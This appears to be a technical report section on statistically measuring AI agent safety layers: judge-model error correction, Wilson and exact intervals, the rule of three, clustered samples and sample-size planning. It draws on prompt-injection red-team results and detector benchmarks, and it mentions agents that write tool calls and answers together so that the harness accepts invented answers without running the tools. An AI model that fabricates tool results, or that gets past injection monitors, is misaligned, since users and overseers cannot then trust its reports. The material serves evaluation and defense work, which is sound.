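### How labeling errors swamp a small rate

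People can't read 100,000 calls, so teams often use a second model as the judge. Suppose a log contains 100,000 harmless calls, of which the layer wrongly blocked 400, and a judge model searches it for these false blocks. The judge flags 90% of them, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the correct verdicts, perhaps because it mistakes ordinary error messages for denials.

The judge finds 360 of the 400 false blocks, but it also marks 996 of the 99,600 correct verdicts as false blocks. It therefore reports 1,356 false blocks, nearly three-quarters of which were correct verdicts, and the measured rate is 1.36% instead of the true 0.4%.

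For false blocks, this problem is mostly avoidable, because the judge only needs to check calls that were blocked. If it checks only the 483 blocks in the worked example, it marks about 361 as false, for a rate of 0.36%. Misses have to be found among the allowed calls, where a judge with the same accuracy would catch about 15 of the 17 misses but also wrongly mark about 995 correct allows as misses. The resulting count would be about sixty times the true number.

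### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the team knows how often the judge is wrong, it can work backwards to the true rate. Write *t* for the true rate of false blocks, *s* for the share of false blocks that the judge recognizes (its sensitivity), and *c* for the share of correct verdicts that it recognizes (its specificity). The rate *p* that the judge reports is the sum of real false blocks it recognizes and correct verdicts it gets wrong:

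*p* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)

Collecting the terms with *t* gives *p* = *t*(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*), and therefore

*t* = (*p* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. In the example, the numerator is 0.01356 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00356 and the denominator is 0.89. Dividing them gives the true rate of 0.4%.

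The result is exact only because the example states *s* and *c* exactly. In practice, the team estimates them by comparing the judge with human labels on a calibration sample. If people check 1,000 correct verdicts and find that the judge got 10 of them wrong, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The formula gives a corrected false-block rate of 0.9% at the lower limit and a negative number, which has to count as zero, at the upper limit.

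The team would need about 48,000 hand-checked correct verdicts to estimate the corrected rate to within 0.1 percentage points. If people labeled 48,000 random verdicts instead, they could count the false blocks and get within about 0.06 points without the judge. A judge is therefore of little use for measuring a rate smaller than its own error rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

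variance of *t* ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

*n* is the number of verdicts that the judge reads, *n*₀ is the number of correct verdicts that people check, and *n*₁ is the number of false blocks that they check. Having the judge read more of the log shrinks only the first term. When *t* is 0.4%, the third term is almost zero, so nearly all the human effort should go into checking correct verdicts.

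The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is a second source of instability. It is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Halving J doubles the width of the interval. The judge in the example has a J of 0.89, so the instability in its estimate comes from the rarity of false blocks. The correction works well on the 483 blocks, where most verdicts are wrong. Assuming a specificity of 95% when the true value is 99% would change the estimate only from 400 false blocks to 396.

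In *ScopeBench*, correcting for the judge's errors gives a reasonable result for one agent and an impossible one for another. In a blinded check by one expert, the judge had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the judge flagged 22.7% of the runs that had no proven violation, and the correction lowers this to 14.6%. With a weaker agent, Trinity Large Thinking, it flagged 9.3% of such runs, less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone. The corrected rate is therefore negative, which would mean that all 16 flagged runs were mistakes.

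The judge's error rates also depend on the cases it evaluates. On an earlier set, the same judge's specificity was only 65.4%, and eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of the five experts had also flagged. If Caldwell and colleagues had used the 65.4% figure, the correction would have removed every unproven violation by Opus as well.

Reusing one calibration can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. The judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and a correction that ignored this difference produced a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. A team comparing two versions of a safety layer could make the same mistake if the new version produces a different kind of block.

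Fiedler recommends calibrating on each system separately and reporting J for each. He also finds that another estimator, PPI++, works better with weak judges. It starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample, then adjusts it by a weighted difference between the judge's rate on the full traffic and the judge's rate on that sample. If the judge is nearly useless, the weight can fall toward zero, which leaves the estimate close to the rate in the human-labeled sample.

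Two other methods combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds assumed limits on how bad the judge can be. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit by converting that limit to the failure rate expected in the judge's labels. For the judge in the example, a limit of 0.5% false blocks becomes 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.005, or 1.45%. The observed 1.36% is lower, but the team would need to show that the gap is larger than the uncertainty in both numbers.

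All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human errors carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. A team can also correct for these human errors if it knows how often its labelers are wrong and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. The mistakes are not independent when the same cases are hard for both.

### Whether the agent's own tool call was right

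A team may also want to know whether the agent's tool calls were correct, which is a separate question from whether the safety layer's verdicts were. If an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, its tool call is wrong, but the layer should allow it because it does no harm. The layer should also block some commands that are well formed.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) measured how often coding agents make calls that assume something false about their environment, for example that a missing file or package exists. It confirmed 9,595 of these "hallucinated" calls among 120,801 (7.9%), with at least one in 43.9% of 4,398 runs. The rate was 8.2% of calls in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones, and about four-fifths of the runs failed, which raises the average. These figures are probably too low, because the search began with error messages and so missed calls that ran without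 error on the wrong file.

When agents recovered from such a call, they typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never successfully retried the call.

Labels are easier to agree on when they depend on facts, such as whether a file exists. Two annotators sorted the confirmed calls into types of error with a kappa of 0.869, compared with 0.64 for the experts who judged authorization. A program can check many of these facts before the call runs. Shan and colleagues' checker caught 72% of hallucinated calls in a test set with a precision of 94%, while the best of three model judges caught 53% with a precision of 69%.

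More than half the calls in that test set were hallucinated. On traffic where 7.9% of calls are hallucinated, the same error rates would give the checker a precision of about 52%. Its precision would probably be higher in practice, because the valid calls in the test set came from suspected failures and were harder to judge than ordinary valid calls.

The choice of correctness test can change the conclusion. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) scored agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A common shortcut is to compare the agent's answer with a stored reference text, but this benchmark's references only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram instead wrote a program that checked which tools ran, with what arguments, and whether the values in the answer came from the tools' outputs.

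On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with the text comparison and 5.6% with the program. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. The text comparison passed many of the invented answers because they mentioned the right city or event. The models are old, so the scores don't describe current agents, but newer agents would face the same problem if the test didn't check which tool calls ran.

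Gurram also changed one argument in the agent's first tool call, for example replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points as measured by the program, but by 2.5 points as measured by a panel of three model judges. The 95% interval for the judges' figure included zero. The judges already marked most answers wrong without the change, so they had little room to detect its effect.

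Human labels did not prevent errors, because the annotators saw the same uninformative references. All three annotators agreed on 91 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.877. Their majority label differed from the program's on 18 runs. A check against the actual tool outputs supported the program in 16 of those runs, and the other two were ambiguous.

The benchmark also included a simple safety layer, a monitor that withheld suspicious answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the monitor lowered the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% by the text comparison, while withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%. This small advantage disappeared under the program's better labels. Of the 186 tasks on which the monitor withheld answers, the agent without it had been wrong on 100, fewer than the 130 expected from a random choice. Some of this gap comes from variation between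 runs, but there is no evidence in these labels that the monitor could tell wrong answers from right ones.

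## How little a small sample of real traffic can show

A measured rate can be wrong even when every label is correct, because it comes from a sample. Auto mode's miss rate on real traffic comes from 52 overeager actions that people at Anthropic happened to catch. Another few months of work would have produced 52 different actions, and the verifier might have missed six or twelve of them.

This variation, called sampling error, is easy to calculate, but many papers don't report it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search for psychology papers that reported a language model's precision and recall. Fewer than half of the papers found gave any measure of uncertainty.

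### How far chance can move a rate

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is nine misses. A verifier with a long-run miss rate of 10% would miss nine or more out of 52 about 7% of the time, and one with a long-run rate of 25% would miss nine or fewer about 13% of the time. Nine misses could therefore come from either verifier, although the second lets through two and a half times as many harmful actions.

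The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

Here *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of items. For nine misses in 52, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. In large samples, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook 95% interval is therefore the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 7.0% to 27.6% in this case.

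Because *n* is under a square root, a team needs four times as many items to halve the width of the interval. The formula doesn't include total traffic, so a random sample of 52 overeager actions is about as informative for a company with a million of them as for one with a thousand.

When events are rare, the precision of an estimated rate depends much more on the number of events than on the number of items sampled. Auto mode's false-block rate is 0.4% of 10,000 calls, or 40 false blocks. Its standard error is about 16% of the rate, compared with 30% for the miss rate, which is based on nine misses. The false-block sample is nearly 200 times as large, but its estimate is only about twice as precise in relative terms.

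The count of nine is inferred from the percentage that Anthropic published. Both that percentage and the first stage's 6.6% may be averages over several runs. Repeated runs on the same actions would not shrink the interval much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten model-judge ratings of the same item were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

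### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook interval works well for large samples and moderate rates, but safety layers usually have small samples, low rates, or both. If a layer misses none of 20 attacks, the observed miss rate is zero, which makes the standard error zero and the interval 0% to 0%. But 20 attacks are too few to show that the layer never misses. If the layer misses one of 52, the interval runs from −1.8% to 5.7%, although a miss rate can't be negative.

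These odd results are signs that the intervals exclude the true rate too often. Suppose a layer's true miss rate is 5% and a team tests it on 20 attacks. The layer will catch all 20 about 36% of the time, and the interval will then contain only 0%. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. In Anglin's simulations, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true rate) sometimes fell to 60% or below for samples under 50 and rates near 0 or 1.

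Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

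Even with 100 items in the simulation, the textbook 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. It missed more often with smaller datasets. The problem is probably worse for safety layers, because their true rates are often near 0% or 100%, while most of the simulated rates were not.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also failed on the small datasets. It draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies among them. If the original data contain no misses, none of the new samples will either, so the interval again has zero width.

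Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead of the textbook one. Both had close to the right coverage at every sample size, and the researchers say these are as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

### The Wilson interval

The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. Wilson's 1927 method instead calculates a separate standard error for each possible true rate. The interval contains every possible rate whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 times the standard error for that possible rate.

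For example, if the true miss rate were 29.7%, the standard error for 52 actions would be 6.3 points. The observed 17.3% is 12.4 points lower, or 1.96 standard errors, so 29.7% is the upper limit of the interval. If the true rate were 9.4%, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the observed rate would be 1.96 standard errors higher, so 9.4% is the lower limit. The interval extends further above the observed rate than below it because higher rates in this range vary more from sample to sample.

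Solving for the two limits gives a formula. For *k* events in *n* items, with *z* = 1.96,

limits = [*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

Here *k* = 9, *n* = 52 and *z*² = 3.84. The part before the ± sign is 9 + 1.92 = 10.92. The square root is √(7.44 + 0.96) = 2.90, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 5.68. The denominator is 55.84. The lower limit is (10.92 − 5.68) ÷ 55.84 = 9.4%, and the upper limit is (10.92 + 5.68) ÷ 55.84 = 29.7%.

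The next table applies both methods to auto mode and two other systems. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a verifier in which a second model can override the first check's flags. The second model wrongly released one of 238 malicious calls. The policy gate in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, let through no unsafe actions in 240 attacks.

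| Result | Events | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, missed overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 7.0% to 27.6% | 9.4% to 29.7% |
| Auto mode, missed synthetic exfiltrations | 57 of 1,000 | 4.3% to 7.1% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Auto mode, false blocks | 40 of 10,000 | 0.28% to 0.52% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Second model, malicious calls released | 1 of 238 | −0.4% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 2.3% |
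| Policy gate, unsafe actions | 0 of 240 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.6% |

Two of these results have the same rate of 0.4%, but one interval is about nine times as wide as the other. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between auto mode's 17% for overeager actions and 5.7% for synthetic exfiltrations, because their intervals don't overlap.

The worked example's precision of 17% is also uncertain. It ranges from 15% to 18% across the miss rate's interval, and from 13% to 22% across the false-block rate's interval, even though the false-block interval is much narrower in percentage points.

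The simplest Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all true rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. For *k* events in *n* items, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.8%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Some papers use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) define in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. If *k* events are observed, the lower limit is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing *k* or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing *k* or fewer. For nine in 52, the interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate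 is, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. A team that has to defend a safety claim might reasonably prefer the exact interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage.

Precision can be especially uncertain in a small deployment, because it depends only on the blocked items. In *CrabTrap*, Torchia reports that a model judge checked 847 requests from one developer's production agent over three days. It blocked 23, of which Torchia considered 18 wrongly blocked and 5 rightly blocked. That is a precision of 22%, with a Wilson interval of 10% to 42%. False blocks made up 2.1% of all requests, with an interval of 1.3% to 3.3%.

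These numbers may not be reliable, because Torchia's description of the software differs from that of Brex, the company that makes it. Torchia describes a proxy that gives a safety score to the responses an agent receives, whereas Brex's *CrabTrap* describes one that judges the agent's outgoing requests and returns either "allow" or "deny". Even if the counts are right, about half the wrong blocks had the same cause, file paths that contained words such as "delete" or "drop", so the 18 errors are not independent and the intervals are too narrow. A miss rate can't be calculated from the log either, because the 824 requests that the judge allowed are not labelled.

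### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, there is a simple upper limit on the true rate. If a layer misses each attack with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

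upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, for example, the true rate could still be 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, 520 prompts would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time.

The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided exact interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7 ÷ *n*. The Wilson interval's upper limit is about 3.8 ÷ *n*. The policy gate's 1.6% limit would be 1.2% under the rule of three, so a buyer comparing two results with no observed failures should check that both vendors used the same method.

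*ToolContractGate* (2026) tests a verifier that checks tool calls against trusted tool descriptions, but it includes only ten safe examples. Even if the verifier blocked none of them, its true false-block rate could be as high as 26%. The paper acknowledges that ten examples are too few to characterize rare false blocks.

A reported failure rate of 0% can include failures, because one failure in 300 also rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI developers' safety reports. Without the number of attempts and the rounding rule, a reader cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

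### The Trajectory Labs test

Trajectory Labs' July 2026 test of auto mode used 72 injection scenarios with ten attempts at each, and it gives both a count and a denominator. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested.

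| Model and mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three Claude models, auto mode | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic published the two Codex results as percentages, and the counts were calculated from those percentages and the 720 attempts. The test used the same simple browser connection for all models, without the safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change its result.

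If the 720 attempts are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for each Claude model. But the ten attempts at each scenario use the same attack on the same task, so an agent that resists the first will probably resist the other nine. If all ten always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

Combining the three Claude models into 2,160 attempts wouldn't solve this problem, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The Claude results also can't show how similar the ten attempts at each scenario are, because every attempt failed. Both limits apply only to scenarios like the ones Trajectory Labs wrote, and to the whole agent rather than the safety layer alone.

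### Calls from the same session

The same problem affects live traffic. False blocks tend to cluster within tasks, so 50 calls from one session carry less information than 50 calls from 50 sessions. The standard correction uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation that lies between sessions instead of within them. For sessions of *m* calls each,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

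effective sample size = *n* ÷ design effect

Suppose a team collects 10,000 calls from 200 sessions, 50 from each, and the correlation within a session is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 10,000 calls carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. With 40 false blocks, the Wilson interval for the false-block rate widens from 0.29–0.54% to 0.2–0.8%.

A correlation of 0.1 between calls in the same session has a large effect when events are rare. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, once one call in a session is falsely blocked, any other call in that session has about a 10% chance of being falsely blocked too.

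The correlation can be much higher in test sets. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions based on each rule. Answers to questions about the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which gives a design effect of about 40. The roughly 5,000 questions therefore carried as much information as 130 independent ones, and accounting for the correlation widened the interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

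The table below applies the correction to the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test, which came in groups of ten.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

If attempts at the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, making a hundred attempts per scenario instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only from 131 to 143. Adding scenarios would help much more. Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring how consistently an agent behaves on the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates this consistency from differences in difficulty between tasks.

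An effective sample size is only an approximation. Kaur advises against using it in the exact interval, which assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. Anglin found that Wilson intervals based on the effective sample size work well if they are adjusted for the number of clusters. The adjustment multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96 ÷ *t*)², where *t* is the corresponding multiplier from Student's *t* distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. This lowers the effective sample size by about 1% for 200 sessions and by 12% for 20.

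Another option is to bootstrap whole sessions. The team draws 200 sessions at random from its 200, with replacement, calculates the false-block rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. *PACE* (2026), which tests a verifier that tracks where data came from, bootstraps complete agent runs because the actions within a run are correlated.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections for clustering underestimate the error when there are only a few clusters, and that test sets often draw on only two to ten sources. A log of 10,000 calls from three engineering teams may describe those teams well, but it shows very little about how much a fourth team might differ.

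Before making any of these corrections, a team has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a hundred attacks, adapting each one based on the response to the previous one. The hundred attacks count as one trial, because an independent repetition would need a fresh start with another operator and no shared information.

The numerator and denominator also have to count the same thing. Kaur describes a report that sampled five responses from an old Claude model to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

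### How large a sample to plan for

The standard-error formula also works backwards. To estimate a rate near *p* to within *d* on either side, a team needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

For a miss rate of about 17% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 217 harmful cases. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 870. Only harmful cases count toward *n*. If 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, the team would need about 217,000 live calls to get 217 harmful ones, and would still have to identify which ones were harmful. This is why a precise miss rate nearly always comes from planted attacks.

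Comparing two versions of a layer takes more data, because both measurements have sampling error. The usual plan accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases for each version is then

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the 0.84 comes from the 80%.

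| Difference to detect | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| False-block rate of 0.4% against 0.8% | about 5,800 harmless calls |
| False-block rate of 0.4% against 0.5% | about 70,000 harmless calls |
| Miss rate of 17% against 12% | about 770 harmful cases |

These figures assume independent cases. With the design effect of 5.9, telling a false-block rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% would take about 34,500 calls for each version, or 690 sessions. Even then, the comparison would miss a doubling one time in five.

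Showing that a rate is low takes fewer cases than showing that it has improved. Kaur calculates that telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 cases for each version, while 299 cases without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1% or more. But a layer with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 attacks in such a test only 22% of the time.

If a team can't get more data, it can calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect with its sample. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, reports this figure for its own experiments as the minimum detectable effect. With 52 overeager actions for each of two verifiers, the miss rate would have to fall from 17% to roughly 2% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A fall from 17% to 10% would be a large improvement in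 practice, but it would usually look like noise.

### Comparing two versions on the same calls

A team can often compare two versions of a safety layer with less data by running both on the same calls. Some calls are harder to judge than others, and with separate samples, one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. Using the same calls removes this source of variation.

Only the calls that exactly one of the two versions gets right help to decide which is better. If the versions are equally good, each of these calls is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

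Suppose the old verifier misses nine of the 52 actions, and the new one catches six of those nine without missing anything new. All six disagreements favor the new version. Six flips of a fair coin all land the same way 1 time in 32, about 3%, so this is reasonable evidence of an improvement. If the new version also missed one action that the old one had caught, the split would be six to one, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 12% of the time. Nine misses against three would not be convincing if the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 52 actions.

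Testing both versions on the same calls can greatly reduce the number of calls needed to detect a change in the false-block rate. In the most favorable case, the new version repeats all of the old version's false blocks and adds an equal number of new ones. About 2,000 shared calls are then enough to detect a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, compared with 5,800 separate calls for each version. If the two versions make mostly different mistakes, sharing calls reduces the number needed only slightly.

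This kind of test takes little work with logged traffic. Brex's proxy can replay past requests against a draft policy and list the verdicts that would change, so reviewers only have to label those. Like shadow mode, a replay can't show how the agent would react to the new blocks.

*NetInjectBench* tested the policy gate and five of the alternatives on the same 240 attacks. A design in which a language model judged each action let through 24 unsafe actions, and the gate let through none. All 24 disagreements favored the gate. A fair coin tossed 24 times would land the same way every time in about 1 of 8 million attempts.

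The Trajectory Labs test is less clear-cut than its totals suggest. If each attempt is counted separately, 42 successes against 0 could hardly be chance. But both systems faced the same 72 scenarios, so it is more natural to compare them scenario by scenario. With ten attempts at each, the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, and five disagreements would all go in the same direction by chance 1 time in 16. The successes were probably spread over more scenarios, which would make the evidence stronger. Even then, the difference between auto mode and Auto-review would reflect the underlying models as well as the two safety layers.

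With the same GPT model, successes fell from 137 to 42, or about 69%, which is a more direct measure of Auto-review. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, because full access turns it off.

### Repeated looks at a growing sample

All these calculations assume that the team fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, logs grow every day, and someone checks the dashboard every morning. If the team tests for a difference at each check and stops as soon as it finds one, it will find differences that don't exist.

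A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team looks at the results once. With five evenly spaced looks as the sample grows, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It is about 19% with ten looks and about 25% with twenty. The chance keeps growing because the observed difference fluctuates around zero, and each look is another opportunity to find it far enough from zero to trigger a false alarm.

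A team can choose a sample size in advance and wait until it is reached before checking the results. If waiting is too risky, it can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among a fixed number of looks at the data. With five looks, each would use a 1% test or a 99% interval, which keeps the total chance at 5% or less. This makes real differences harder to detect, so the team should plan for a larger sample. If a new version causes serious harm, such as deleting a production database, the team can turn it off before the sample is complete.

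Testing many things at once also produces false alarms. A team that compares two versions on 20 kinds of tool call should expect one false alarm at the 5% level even if the versions are identical. *PACE* specifies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, the difference with the smallest p-value must pass at 0.25% (5% ÷ 20), the next at 5% ÷ 19, and so on until one fails.

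Kaur recommends that before an evaluation begins, developers publish the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule. For a safety layer, the plan could be as short as "5,800 harmless calls for each version, one comparison, and no release if false blocks have risen significantly". An outsider could then check whether the team followed it.

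## Why rates change from one workload to another

Collecting more data from one workload reduces sampling error but doesn't show what the rate would be on another. If Anthropic measured auto mode's false-block rate on a million tool calls instead of 10,000 and again found 0.4%, the 95% interval would narrow to roughly 0.39–0.41%, but it would still apply only to the work of Anthropic's own employees. The true rate might be 2% at an accounting firm whose agents mostly query tax databases.

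The two companies differ in their workload, meaning the mix of tasks, tools, content and attacks that the safety layer faces. A change in workload can shift a rate much more than sampling error does.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. BIPIA contains emails, tables and coding answers with instructions planted in them. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that can use a bank account, a calendar and similar services. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

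Both agent benchmarks include the correct tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environments without a language model and recorded the outputs. The environments contained no injected instructions, so every output was harmless and every flag was a false alarm.

Liu created injected outputs by planting attacks wherever an outsider could write text in AgentDojo, such as a calendar event's description, and running the same calls again. Liu labeled an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean environment. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output. As a result, the search missed one attack every time it appeared and labeled those outputs harmless, so correct catches would have counted as false alarms. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu put them in product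 names, which an outside seller would write on a real marketplace.

The table shows seven of the detectors. It lists false-block rates at each detector's default threshold, and the shares caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items in the same set.

| Detector | False blocks, AgentDojo | False blocks, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
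| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Across all fifteen, false-block rates ranged from 0% to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from 0% to 93.1% on τ-bench. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard, for example, gave the maximum score to the tool output "Password updated."

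Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which measures how often pairs of detectors come in the same order on both benchmarks. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For false-block rates on the two agent benchmarks, it was 0.67, so about five pairs in six kept their order. For the share of injections caught, it was only 0.28 between the agent benchmarks and 0.01, no better than chance, between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

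A team can therefore learn something about a detector's false blocks from another agent benchmark, but much less about its misses. Tests on ordinary text are a poor guide even to false blocks on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30% and 67% of the tool outputs.

These correlations come from only fifteen detectors, so the true correlation behind the 0.28 could easily be zero or a higher, more useful value. Both agent benchmarks are also simulations, with tidier outputs than those of real tools.

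Liu also tried two small general-purpose models as judges, giving them the user's request along with each output. They caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks but only 8% and 15% on BIPIA. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks, whereas many BIPIA attacks only change how the agent words its answer. A different instruction might have helped, but Liu didn't test one.

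### Why PIGuard did so well on one benchmark

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a November 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai, PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both BIPIA's emails and its tables, so a team choosing from that comparison would probably have picked it. In Liu's test, at a 1% false-block rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's.

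PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, some with attacks and some without. Liu tested on a separate half of BIPIA's attacks, none of which appear in that set, so PIGuard can't have memorized them. But it had been trained on attacks generated by the same process and inserted into the same kinds of documents.

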